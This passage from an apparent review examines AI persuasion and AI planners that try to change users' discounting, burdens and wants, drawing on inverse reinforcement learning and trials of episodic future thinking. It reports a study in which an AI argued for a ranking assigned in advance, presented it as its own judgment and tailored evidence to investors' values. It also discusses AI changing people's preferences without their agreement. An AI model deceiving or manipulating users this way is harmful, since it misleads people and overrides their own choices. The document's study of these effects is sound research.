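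Hackenburg and colleagues also measured real donations to Save the Children and found that the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), 576 US participants chose between products. Those who talked with an AI that had a visible character made more sustainable choices immediately afterwards than those who had a parallel conversation in text alone. Later, the people who had talked with the beluga whale character differed most clearly from the control group.

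### Changing a ranking without new evidence

Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of merit, and presented it as its own judgment. It used the same company data and sequence of arguments in every group, but the researchers varied how it presented the evidence.

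For half the participants, the AI matched its tone and style to their personality. This had no reliable effect on the rankings. Separately, for half the participants, it tied the evidence to their job, age, income and values. It might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Tailoring the evidence in this way raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking.

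The participants who received these tailored arguments felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Their stated likelihood of investing in the AI's top choice did not rise significantly more than other participants'. The framing may therefore have affected close decisions without greatly changing how much anyone valued a company. The researchers measured only the immediate effect, and no one invested real money.

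### Is it the variable or the reasoning?

One way to distinguish persuasion from parameter change is by which variable changes. By this test, giving someone a corrected success rate is persuasion because it changes a belief. Guiding them through an exercise in imagining a healed shoulder is a parameter change, even though the exercise uses words, because it aims to change their discount factor.

The exercise might also change beliefs, for example if the patient realises how much they would enjoy swimming again. A researcher could test for a change in discounting by offering the patient, before and after the exercise, a choice between 10 now and a guaranteed 15 in two days. The exercise contains no information about the money, so a new willingness to wait would suggest that discounting had changed. Experiments on imagining the future often use choices of this kind.

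The formal model provides a stricter check. A message that the sender would send whatever the facts were cannot change a Bayesian's belief. The app gives the same exercise to patients who will recover and to patients who won't, so being given the exercise is not evidence of recovery. But this check would also exclude ordinary arguments. A perfect Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows, so she would learn nothing from a mathematical proof. Real people learn when someone points out the implications of facts they already know.

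A second test is whether the influence works through the person's own reasoning, which is similar to the test in some legal definitions of manipulation. A proof meets this test, so it counts as persuasion. The imagining exercise is harder to classify. The patient takes part knowingly and can stop, but the exercise gives them no reason to care about next spring. The same technique could make tonight's film more vivid and lead them to skip the session.

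Framing is hard to classify with either test. When Rahman and colleagues' AI connected a company to someone's wish for lasting value, it may have led the person to give durability more weight, or it may have helped them see which company suited priorities they already had. Either would produce the same new ranking. To tell them apart, a researcher could give the person an unrelated choice in which durability also mattered. A general change in weight should affect that choice, but a new belief about one company should not.

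The two tests give the most sharply different results for moral argument. If a good argument convinces someone that animals' suffering matters, it has changed what they value by giving them a reason. This is a parameter change by the first test and persuasion by the second. Someone who thinks moral claims can be true or false could call it persuasion by both tests, since the person who was convinced has come to believe something about what is right.

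*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far people's moral judgments moved towards the position a chatbot argued for. On an index where higher numbers mean more movement towards that position, the average was 0.087 after a moral conversation and −0.020 after a neutral one. Two weeks later, the averages were 0.158 and 0.030. The comparisons involved only about 50 people, and the later difference was barely significant. People's judgments may also have changed because they formed new beliefs about the consequences of an act, without any change in their values.

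| Influence | What changes | Does it work through reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient the true success rate | A belief | Yes |
| Inventing a higher success rate | A belief | Yes, from a false premise |
| Guiding a patient to imagine recovery | The discount factor, perhaps also beliefs about the goal | Partly |
| Tying a company's record to a person's values | The weight on an outcome, or a belief about what suits them | Partly |
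| Making a moral argument | A value, or a belief about what is right | Yes, if the argument is what convinces them |
| Winning a person's trust | How far they update on later messages | Only if they judge the source's record |
| Giving a badge that makes a session feel lighter | The felt burden | Hardly |

Neither test separates helpful from harmful influence. An invented success rate changes only a belief and works through the patient's reasoning, yet it could lead them to spend months on a treatment that fails. A patient who asks for help caring more about next spring may welcome a change in their discounting. But the designer of that exercise cannot defend it with the guarantees of Bayesian persuasion, which hold only while the patient's preferences, including their discounting, stay the same.

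## What happens when the planner's model of the person is wrong?

An AI that changes how a patient discounts the future has to predict what the patient will do before and after the change. It may misjudge why the patient skips sessions and so change the wrong parameter. It may also assume the wrong form of discounting and so help at the wrong times.

### Two causes of the same behaviour

Steep discounting and a goal that seems worth little can lead to the same choices, as Nofshin pointed out, but they need different treatment. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take a distraction worth 0.25 now or reach a goal in three steps. Ana has a discount factor γ of 0.6 and values the goal at 1, so it is worth 0.216 to her today. Ben has a γ of 0.95 but values the goal at only 0.24, so it is worth 0.206 to him. Both take the distraction because it is worth more to them today than the goal.

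Raising Ana's γ to 0.7 would make the goal worth 0.343 to her, and she would pursue it. No increase in γ would work for Ben, because the goal would be worth only 0.24 to him even with no discounting. An AI that mistook Ben for someone like Ana would keep trying to make him more patient. It could discover its mistake by offering both of them a version of the goal one step away. Ana would value that at 0.6 and accept, while Ben would value it at 0.228 and still take the distraction.

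*Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to work out in advance which traits a task can reveal. Its simulated people differ in γ and in confidence, the chance they think their actions have of working as intended. A "behaviour map", with γ on one axis and confidence on the other, shows what a person with each combination would do. People in the same region of the map behave alike, so no amount of observation in that task can tell them apart.

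In a task with a small reward nearby and a bigger one further away, behaviour depended mostly on γ. An AI observing this task could tell short-sighted people from far-sighted ones but could learn little about their confidence. In another task, where a short route ran beside a cliff and a longer route avoided it, confidence changed the behaviour of far-sighted people. An AI that observed someone in both tasks could therefore learn about both traits, although Ankile and colleagues did not test this. They also did not vary how much people value the goal, so their maps do not cover Ana and Ben.

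Other researchers have automated the choice of tasks. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that generates informative environments and report that it improves estimates of people's rewards. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the AI picks each new environment based on what the person did in earlier ones. A therapy app has less freedom than these algorithms because it cannot move a patient's recovery two weeks closer to see how they react.

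A planner also faces the harder problem of predicting how someone would act with different discounting. Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour. They prove that in nearly every task, two different sets of rewards can produce the same behaviour under the person's present discounting but different behaviour once the weight on the next step changes. Even unlimited data would not remove this ambiguity. An AI that has only watched a patient therefore cannot be sure what a higher γ would lead them to do unless it makes further assumptions about what they want.

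The AI planner can learn more about a person by intervening. For a simple class of problems, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that rewards can be determined up to a constant by observing two agents who share them but have different discount rates. A patient with and without an intervention on the discount factor γ resembles two such agents. But the AI would also need to know how much it had changed γ, and its first interventions would be experiments on someone it did not yet understand.

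Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate discounting from everyday choices. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. A change that affects only future payoffs, such as a new rule about the later running costs of a car, provides better evidence. They prove that such a change narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one.

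Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second unknown. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that choices can give a precise estimate of the product βδ but only rough estimates of β and δ separately. A planner may need the separate values, as the goal-setter in Akagi and Kurashima's model does. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for preference reversals, or for people's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

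### How much harm can a small error do?

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in γ can ruin an estimate of what someone wants. Suppose each state has a number, and the reward for every move is changed by adding γ times the new state's number and subtracting the old state's. Over a whole sequence of moves, these changes cancel except for the starting state's number, so the person behaves exactly as before. But they cancel only if the formula uses the person's own γ. If the numbers are around 1,000, an error of 0.01 in γ leaves about 10 at each step, which would outweigh a goal worth 1.

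Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct a case in which a small error has a large effect, but they consider it unlikely in practice. They prove that the expected squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in predicted behaviour, provided, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch away. Better models of behaviour also gave better estimates of reward in their simulations, which included short-sighted people and people still learning the task, and in a game based on data from ten human players.

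For an error in the discount factor, their bound is proportional to the size of the error divided by (1 − true γ)(1 − assumed γ). Mistaking a γ of 0.5 for 0.6 gives 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. Mistaking 0.89 for 0.99 gives about 91, so the guarantee is far weaker for people who discount little. The proof also assumes that only one set of rewards fits the data best, which excludes the confusion between Ana and Ben. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate this assumption. But their own theorem allows rewards of any form, and they accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the worst cases. The chainworld restricts rewards to a goal, a burden and a few other quantities.

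Modeling the right type of error also matters. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were close to rational did more damage than any differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who can look only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. An AI that assumes they can see both will conclude that the distant reward is not much better. A therapy planner that made this mistake might conclude that a patient does not care about recovering.

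### Treating a hyperbolic person as an exponential one

Moore and colleagues study what happens when a planner models a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one. In their model, a person can reach either a goal worth 1 or a distraction worth less. The AI can either do nothing or make the person more far-sighted for one step by lowering k in their discount function, 1/(1 + kt).

Moore and colleagues compare an AI that assumes the person discounts exponentially with one that models the person correctly. A missed intervention (false negative) occurs when only the correct AI would intervene, and an unnecessary intervention (false positive) occurs when only the exponential AI would.

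They propose that the AI use a discount factor of

γ_safe = 1/(1 + k).

An older alternative is the mean hazard rate, exp(−k). Sozou explains hyperbolic discounting as a response to uncertain hazard. In that account, k is the average hazard, and exp(−k) is the discount factor for someone who faces a constant hazard of k.

γ_safe avoids misses because it never makes the person look more patient than they are. A hyperbolic discounter takes the largest cut in a reward's value over the first step of delay, when its weight falls from 1 to 1/(1 + k), and smaller proportional cuts over later steps. An exponential discounter with γ_safe takes the largest cut at every step. So whenever the real person prefers the distraction to a more distant goal, the modelled person does too. The mean hazard rate is always lower than γ_safe, so it avoids misses for the same reason, but it exaggerates the person's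 impatience more and triggers more unnecessary help.

The proof also requires the AI to assume that its intervention is as strong as possible, raising γ to 1. Otherwise the AI might conclude that the person needs help but do nothing because it expects the help to fail. The formulas for both discount factors assume that each action's outcome is certain, that there is no burden, and that people always take the option they value more.

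Suppose k is 1, the distraction is available at once, and the goal is three steps away. The person values the goal at 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so they need help if the distraction is worth 0.4, but not if it is worth 0.2 or 0.1.

| Discount factor the AI assumes | Modelled worth of the goal | Distraction worth 0.4 | Distraction worth 0.2 | Distraction worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (mean hazard rate) | 0.05 | Helps | Helps unnecessarily | Helps unnecessarily |
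| 0.5 (γ_safe) | 0.125 | Helps | Helps unnecessarily | Does nothing, correctly |
| 0.63 (fitted to the distances) | 0.25 | Helps | Does nothing, correctly | Does nothing, correctly |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | Misses | Does nothing, correctly | Does nothing, correctly |

With a γ of 0.63, the AI would make no errors here, but it could calculate that value only if it knew the distances to the goal and the distraction. To calculate γ_safe, it needs only k, which Moore and colleagues suggest estimating with a questionnaire about choices between sums of money. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the estimate of this person's k were 0.25, the AI would calculate a γ_safe of 0.8 and miss the case where they needed help.

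Assuming that the intervention is maximally strong can also cause errors. Suppose the intervention lowers the person's k only from 1 to 0.7. The goal is then worth 0.32 to them, so they still take the distraction, which is worth 0.4. The AI intervenes because it expects the intervention to work, but the person's choice doesn't change. Moore and colleagues' definition counts this as an unnecessary intervention, though their proof that a higher γ reduces such errors considers only people who were already heading for the goal.

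### Why the more accurate model did worse

Moore and colleagues then ran simulations without most of the simplifying assumptions. They generated 1,000 random MDPs of 8 to 20 states and ran each five times. The people faced burdens, sometimes chose the worse option, and had values of k between 0.1 and 5. The AI had to learn from experience where each action led.

An AI that always intervened never missed anyone, but its false-positive rate was 0.8. The false-positive rate was 0.075 with the mean hazard rate and lower still with γ_safe. γ_safe also earned more reward overall, especially with very short-sighted people, though the mean hazard rate did slightly better for people with a small k.

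Surprisingly, γ_safe also beat an AI that used an approximation of the correct, hyperbolic model. The hyperbolic AI predicted more accurately how much people valued their options, yet it missed more interventions. When the researchers gave it the true map of where actions led, it performed as well as an AI that knew everything about the person. Moore and colleagues therefore attribute its failures to errors in the map it had to learn. A likely explanation is that an accurate model of the person leaves no margin for such errors. If the AI wrongly believes that the goal is one step closer than it is, an accurate model can lead it to conclude that a person who needs help will manage alone. Because γ_safe understates the goal's worth, it may still trigger help.

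However, the AIs in this comparison differed in more than their discount functions. Those with fixed exponential discounting assumed that their interventions had the maximum effect, while the hyperbolic AI used the true effect and could reject an intervention as too weak to be worthwhile. This may explain some of the hyperbolic AI's extra misses. Every run also began in a state where the best policy was to intervene, which favours an AI inclined to do so. An app whose users mostly manage alone would have more opportunities to intervene unnecessarily.

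γ_safe was most useful when the goal was close. At a delay of ten steps, a person with a k of 1 gives a reward a weight of 0.09, while an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.5 gives it 0.001. An AI that learned γ from behaviour did worse than γ_safe at short distances, but γ_safe lost its advantage as the goal moved further away. Moore and colleagues suggest starting with γ_safe and adjusting it as data accumulate.

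### What the models leave out

Neither Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning nor Moore and colleagues' version of it represents habituation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that repeated messages can also become a burden, and that a missing response may signal disengagement.

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) found that suggestions to be more active brought diminishing returns later in a study. Some participants may have formed a habit and no longer needed prompts, while others may have grown tired of the messages and stopped paying attention. An AI that sees only a weaker response cannot tell these groups apart, although the second may still need a different kind of help. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) offers methods for timing prompts when people get used to them and become more responsive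 again after a break.

Habituation also means that an unnecessary intervention can cause a later failure. Suppose the person with a k of 1 has a goal three steps beyond a distraction worth 0.35. A fresh intervention lowers k by 0.5, which raises the goal's worth from 0.25 to 0.4, so the person pursues the goal. If the AI used the intervention unnecessarily the day before and habituation has halved its effect, k falls only to 0.75. The goal is then worth 0.31, and the person takes the distraction. The AI could still use γ_safe to detect that the person needed help, but the intervention would be too weak to change their choice.

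If an intervention has lasting effects, the AI's estimate of k goes out of date. Suppose someone's k falls from 1 to 0.5 after weeks of exercises in imagining the future. An AI that still uses a γ of 0.5 will treat them as more short-sighted than they are and keep intervening. If they instead come to rely on the exercises, and their k rises to 2 when they don't do them, an AI using the same γ can fail to intervene when they need it. They value a goal one step beyond the distraction at 0.33, but the AI estimates 0.5, so it doesn't intervene when they face a distraction worth 0.4, which they will choose over the goal.

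The models also leave out the person's learning, although Ankile and colleagues expect someone whose beliefs differ greatly from reality to revise them with experience. If a patient does more exercises because they have seen results, an AI that assumes fixed beliefs could attribute the change to its own interventions.

Finally, Moore and colleagues leave out preference reversal, although it is the best-known consequence of hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the distraction is worth 0.3 and is five steps away, and the goal is worth 1 and is three steps beyond it. For a person with a k of 1, the distraction is worth 0.3/6 = 0.05 and the goal 1/9 = 0.11, so they set out for the goal. When they reach the distraction, it is worth 0.3 and the goal only 0.25, so they stop. An exponential model with a γ of 0.5 predicts that they will choose the distraction from the beginning. The AI would therefore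 try to change their discounting when they already want the goal.

At that moment, the AI might do better to offer the person a way to commit, such as a booking they cannot cancel. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether an AI with an exponential model could plan this kind of intervention. Such a model contains no preference reversals, so the AI has no reason to offer a commitment.

### Is a missed intervention worse than an unnecessary one?

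Moore and colleagues consider missing someone who needs help worse than intervening unnecessarily, because a person who misses out on help fails to reach their goal. Their theory therefore rules out all misses first and only then reduces unnecessary interventions, so avoiding unnecessary interventions, however many, never justifies a miss.

If the two errors were equally bad, γ_safe would not always be the best choice. In the example with the goal three steps beyond the distraction, γ_safe is 0.5 and causes unnecessary help when the distraction is worth between 0.125 and 0.25, while a γ of 0.7 causes misses when it is worth between 0.25 and 0.343. If the distraction's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, γ_safe makes an error 12.5% of the time and the higher γ 9.3%.

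In the simulations, the AI gained 1 when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when they reached the distraction, and lost 0.1 for each intervention. If one intervention is enough to change the outcome from the distraction to the goal, it adds 2 to the AI's score before the penalty, so intervening is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the person needs it. The paper's appendix gives the penalty as 0.2, which would raise the threshold to 10%.

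These penalties suit an unwanted notification. They are harder to defend if changing someone's discounting or desires is itself a harm, for example because the person never agreed to it. That harm would apply to every intervention, including the ones that lead to the goal. If it were as large as 1, the AI should intervene only when it was more than 50% sure that the person needed help. If it were 2 or more, the AI should never intervene, even when it was certain that the person needed help.

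The judgement also depends on the goal being worth more to the person than the distraction, which Moore and colleagues assume for everyone. This assumption excludes someone like Ben, who values the goal at 0.24 and the distraction at 0.25. An AI that assumed he valued the goal at 1 would count it as a failure each time he chose the distraction, even though he preferred it.

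## Can discounting and preferences be changed in real people?

Every planner in the examples so far had an intervention that could raise γ or lighten a burden by a known amount. Real interventions may be weaker, wear off sooner, or change something else. Episodic future thinking, the exercise that Nofshin and colleagues suggest, is one of the best-studied candidates for raising γ. *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of it and found the strongest evidence for changes in discounting, with much less for changes in health.

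### Measuring how much a person discounts

Researchers measure discounting by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Epstein, Paluch and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss*, first offered $50 now or $100 after a delay. The immediate offer then fell to $25 if the person took the $50, or rose to $75 if they chose to wait. Each later change was half the size of the previous one. After six choices, the immediate offer showed roughly what the delayed $100 was worth to the person. The researchers repeated this for seven delays between one month and ten years, then found the k for which the hyperbolic function best fitted the answers.

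Someone who is indifferent between $70 now and $100 in 30 days has a k of about 0.014 per day, because 100/(1 + 30k) = 70. Researchers usually analyse the natural logarithm, ln k, because a few people have a very large k.

In *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task, with $1,000 as the later sum, to people who met the criteria for the disorder. The participants' average ln k was about −5 at the start. If delay is measured in days, as is usual, k is about 0.0067, and a delay of about five months halves the value of the $1,000 to them.

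These people are very patient compared with the simulated ones. Moore and colleagues gave their simulated people a k between 0.1 and 5 per step, and a k of 0.0067 per day comes to 0.1 per step only if each step lasts 15 days. With one-day steps, γ_safe for a typical participant is 0.993, which is too close to the maximum of 1 to rise by the 0.3 that Nofshin and colleagues simulated. A planner using this value would conclude that short-sightedness had little to do with the drinking. But people may discount a drink tonight, or the relief of skipping a session, much more steeply than they discount money, and the sums of money are usually hypothetical. Estimating k from choices about money, as Moore and colleagues suggest, may therefore give a planner the wrong number.

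### What imagining the future does

*Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) distinguishes episodic future thinking from general knowledge about the future, such as knowing that France would host the 2023 Rugby World Cup without imagining a trip there.

In Epstein and colleagues' version, people matched each of the seven delays with an event they were looking forward to. They described each event in the present tense, including where they were, who was with them and how they felt. For example, before choosing between $100 in a year and less money now, they read their one-year event aloud and imagined it.

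Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022), in *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles and found that imagining the future made people's choices more far-sighted by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.55. At that effect size, the average person who imagines the future is more far-sighted than about two thirds of the comparison group. In Fontes and colleagues' sample, where ln k had a standard deviation of about 2.5, the same effect would divide k by three and lengthen the delay at which $1,000 loses half its value from five months to fifteen.

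The effect remained after Rösch and colleagues adjusted for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It was larger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and related to the delayed choice, and in groups prone to impulsive choices, such as people with obesity. Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, also report benefits for people with higher weight.

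*Episodic future thinking in type 2 diabetes* (Brown, Bickel and colleagues, 2023), the largest trial in Song and colleagues' review, included 434 adults. After one online session, those who had imagined future events discounted 0.49 standard deviations less than those who had thought about health information. The number of events may matter, since in another trial that Song and colleagues describe, imagining three events reduced discounting but imagining one did not.

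Some experiments have found no effect. García-Rangel, Reyes-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers*, detected no reduction in discounting among 86 people. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) examined how people value years of life rather than money and found no significant effect. If the exercise changes how people discount money but not years of healthy life, it may not change how a therapy planner's patients discount the future benefit of a healed shoulder.

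Other kinds of training have had less consistent results. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* includes a study in which working memory training reduced discounting among 27 people in treatment for stimulant use, and another in which it made no difference among 56 people on methadone. In a third study, of 48 healthy people, visualisation training did not reduce discounting, and the trained group discounted more steeply afterwards than the control group.

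### Does the effect outlast the cue?

Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning assumes that each intervention lasts one step. Fontes and colleagues' trial fits that assumption fairly well. Its 64 participants wanted to drink less but had no immediate plans for treatment. They were assigned to imagine either future events or, in the control group, events from the previous two days. For four weeks, both groups received two text messages a day reminding them of their events. In the two laboratory sessions where the events appeared above the choices, people who had imagined the future discounted less than at the start and less than the control group. At the end of the four weeks, when they chose without the events on screen, their discounting had risen again and no longer differed from the control group's.

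A test one month later gave less clear results. Discounting had not risen significantly from its level with the events on screen, but it was also not significantly lower than the control group's. Only 52 people completed the trial, so a modest lasting effect could have gone undetected.

Epstein and colleagues did find an effect without cues. The 64 people in their trial all had prediabetes (raised blood sugar that can develop into type 2 diabetes) and followed the same six-month weight-loss programme. From the seventh week, an app prompted one group to imagine future events and use them in decisions about food and exercise. It prompted the other group equally often to report a recent decision and a recent challenge. By the end, the first group's discounting had fallen more than the second's, whether or not the events were on screen, though the result without them was only just significant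 (p = 0.048).

Much of the fall in discounting was unrelated to imagining the future, since discounting also fell significantly in the control group. Across the two groups, ln k measured without cues fell by 1.68 on average, so k fell by a factor of more than five. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from repeating the test, or that planning menus made them more far-sighted. Without a control group, the whole change would have looked like an effect of the exercise.

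The two trials' results may differ because Epstein and colleagues' participants had more practice. They used their events for about eighteen weeks rather than four, rehearsed them for particular temptations and rewrote the nearest ones every four weeks. But the uncued test came just a week after the final cued one, so some people may still have been picturing their events without being told to. The trial also did not follow them long enough to show whether their discounting would have risen again.

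A planner would need to know which trial is the better guide. The patient can gradually stop using the app if practice changes γ permanently, but will always need it for difficult choices if γ returns to its old value as soon as the cue disappears.

### Does behaviour change as well?

People who discount steeply tend to eat more, move less and smoke more, according to research that Brown and Stein cite. This association does not show that lowering someone's discounting will change their behavior, so trials have to measure both discounting and behavior.

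Fontes and colleagues asked people every morning how many drinks they had had the day before. Drinks per day fell steadily in the group that imagined the future, while in the control group they fell at first and then returned to the starting level. These patterns differed significantly, but neither group drank significantly less than the other at any stage. Breath tests broadly agreed with the self-reports. The researchers stopped counting drinks when the text messages stopped, so it is unknown whether the reduction lasted.

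The timing also makes discounting a doubtful explanation. Drinking was lower at the end of the four weeks, when discounting without cues had already risen again. Each message might still have made people more far-sighted for a few minutes, which could have been enough to prevent a drink. Fontes and colleagues also suggest that the exercise might affect the motivation to drink in a way that doesn't involve discounting.

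In Epstein and colleagues' trial, participants lost almost 10 kilograms on average, and 68% ended below the prediabetes range for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The two groups did not differ in weight, HbA1c or physical activity. Epstein and colleagues think the weight-loss programme was so effective that the exercise could add little.

The trial was also too small to be conclusive. With 32 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. In earlier work by the same team, changes in discounting and changes in HbA1c had a correlation of 0.33. If imagining the future shifts discounting by 0.44 standard deviations, and HbA1c changes in line with that correlation, we should expect a difference in HbA1c of about 0.44 × 0.33 = 0.15 standard deviations. A trial of this size would usually miss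 it. It would also be a small benefit for months of daily practice.

The table sets these trials beside five others from Song and colleagues' review. Each compares people who imagined future events with a control group.

| People | Length of practice | Did discounting fall more than in the control group? | Did behaviour or health improve more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 with alcohol use disorder (Fontes and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Only with the events on screen | Drinking followed a different course, but its level did not differ |
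| 64 with prediabetes (Epstein and colleagues) | 18 weeks | Yes, with and without the events | No |
| 67 with prediabetes | At least twice a day, total length not reported | Yes | No change in food bought or eaten |
| 60 mothers with overweight or obesity | 7 to 10 days | No | Closer adherence to a healthy diet |
| 60 with overweight or obesity | Once a day for a week | No | No |
| 33 with overweight or obesity | 1 week | No | No |
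| 250 with chronic pain | One session | Yes | Less severe pain, by their own report |

In two of these trials, discounting fell without any detectable benefit for behaviour or health. Among the mothers, diet improved without a detectable fall in discounting. If the planner's model were complete, discounting and behaviour should usually change together. Small samples could explain some of these mismatches, but the diet result suggests that thinking about the future can help people in ways other than changing γ. It might remind them of a goal or prompt them to plan a meal.

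The pain trial comes closest to supporting the planner's account, because a statistical analysis attributed the reduction in pain to the change in discounting. But the trial measured both in a single session, so a better mood could have improved participants' answers on both.

There is some evidence that eating can change outside the laboratory. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a review of everyday choices between present and future, cites a study in which people who imagined the future ate fewer calories in a food court. A review by Song and colleagues describes what appears to be the same trial, which included 29 women and lasted one day. Half the trials in that review lasted a single session and none lasted longer than six months, while a patient with a chronic illness has to maintain a change in behavior for years.

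### Changing wants and burdens

Researchers can also measure how much a person wants something. Fontes and colleagues asked people how many drinks they would have at each of 13 prices, from free to $80 a drink. Someone who wants alcohol more should choose more drinks when they are free and keep buying as the price rises. Imagining the future did not detectably change these answers, even though it changed choices about money in the same sessions.

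The content of the imagined event may determine whether people's wants change along with their discounting. In a trial of 255 people with obesity that Song and colleagues describe, one group imagined ordinary pleasant events and another imagined events connected with a health goal. Discounting fell in both groups, but only the health-goal group craved fast food less and planned to buy less of it than people who recalled ordinary past events. In the planner's terms, the health version raised γ and also lowered the reward of the distraction. An app that recorded only the change in γ would model its intervention incorrectly. However, two other studies reached opposite results on whether imagining ordinary events reduces demand for fast food.

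To change burden, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning relies on badges, messages and payments, which can change behaviour without changing how a task feels. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) tested how a step-by-step score affected 353 people who designed chairs on a computer. Each person had to make chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. They worked for five minutes without feedback, then for another five with a score out of 100 after every change. For half of them, the score reflected how closely the chair resembled those that earlier participants had made for the same goal, while for the other half it rewarded an arbitrary set of features.

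People made more changes, and made them faster, with either score on screen. The relevant score rose by 19 points on average between the two periods, although practice may explain some of this, since everyone worked without a score first. The arbitrary score did not mislead people much, since their chairs did better on the relevant score, which they could not see, than on the arbitrary one. Nath and colleagues conclude that the scores changed behaviour but did not seem to change what people were trying to make.

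That is encouraging for anyone who worries that a badge will replace a person's own goal, but the test was mild, because the task lasted minutes and the score earned people nothing. The experiment also didn't follow people after the scores stopped, so it could not show whether they had come to depend on them. Some participants said that the score made them anxious or left them feeling less in control, so feedback meant to make the task more rewarding may have made it more of a burden for them.

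Psychologists have long debated whether outside rewards make people lose interest in tasks they used to do for their own sake, so what happens after rewards stop matters. The patient two steps from recovery in the earlier example exercises without help, because at a burden of 1 per session, pursuit is worth 1.0 and giving up is worth 0.33. If a course of badges ended and left the sessions feeling like a burden of 1.5, pursuit would be worth 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, which is less than giving up. The patient would then stop exercising without help, and the app would have caused that.

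Lieder and colleagues' trial of points for drinking water showed no sign of such harm, since people who had received points did no worse than the others after the points stopped. Fontes and colleagues note that contingency management, which rewards patients for meeting treatment goals such as abstinence, sometimes has only short-term effects. They suggest combining it with episodic future thinking, hoping that the reduction in discounting will last after the rewards end. Their own results after four weeks of practice give little reason to expect this, but Epstein and colleagues' results after eighteen weeks give slightly more.

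### When an AI chooses the intervention

The trials of future thinking above all used fixed schedules, but an AI planner would have to choose the right intervention for each person at each moment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner of this kind on people making decisions about exercise prescriptions. The planner could, for example, give a recommendation with an explanation, give only an explanation, or let the person ask for help.

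The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received randomly chosen types of help. An algorithm then learned from these records which type to offer, based on how certain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking. One version was optimized for correct decisions and another for people's learning, which the researchers measured with questions that people answered without the AI.

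In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version designed to improve decisions led to significantly more correct ones than any other kind of support. The version designed to improve learning led to more learning than the other version only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoyed thinking less. Buçinca and colleagues note that researchers know of very few kinds of AI help that reliably teach people. A planner can choose only among the interventions it has, so if none of them changes the person much, better timing will not make it effective.

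This experiment measured skill, not discounting, burden or wants, and the planner treated enjoyment of thinking as a fixed trait. But the pattern of results resembled that in the future-thinking trials. People did better while they had support, but it was harder to change what they could do without it.

The stated purpose of Nofshin's language-learning study is to test whether Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning measurably improves behavioural outcomes. Nofshin chose language learning because it is difficult at first, its benefits come late, and participants are easy to recruit. If learners studied more under the planner, that would be good evidence that the planner is useful, but it would not show that the planner had raised anyone's γ, because a well-timed reminder could also make them study more.

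The same caution applies to systems that people use for weeks without any such plan. Velez and colleagues' experiment with an assistant, for example, measured attitudes to a policy rather than wants. To find out whether an AI companion changes what its users want, researchers could adapt the task about buying drinks. They could ask people how much free time they would give up for an hour with the companion and how much for an evening with friends, both before they first use it and some weeks later. They could then compare the answers with those of people assigned to wait before using it. A rise in use alone would not show that wants had changed, since people may use a companion more because they have become lonelier.

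### What would a convincing test look like?

To test whether a physical therapy app gets patients to exercise by making them discount the future less, its developer would need to measure their discounting before they start using the app, and again weeks later with no imagined events on screen. The questions should include choices like those in therapy, such as a free evening now or a longer walk without pain next month, as well as choices between sums of money.

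The developer should also measure burden and desire for the goal, because an exercise meant to change one parameter may change another. To isolate burden, the developer can ask how much a patient would need to be paid for an equally unpleasant session that did nothing for the shoulder. If that amount falls after a course of badges, the sessions themselves now feel less burdensome.

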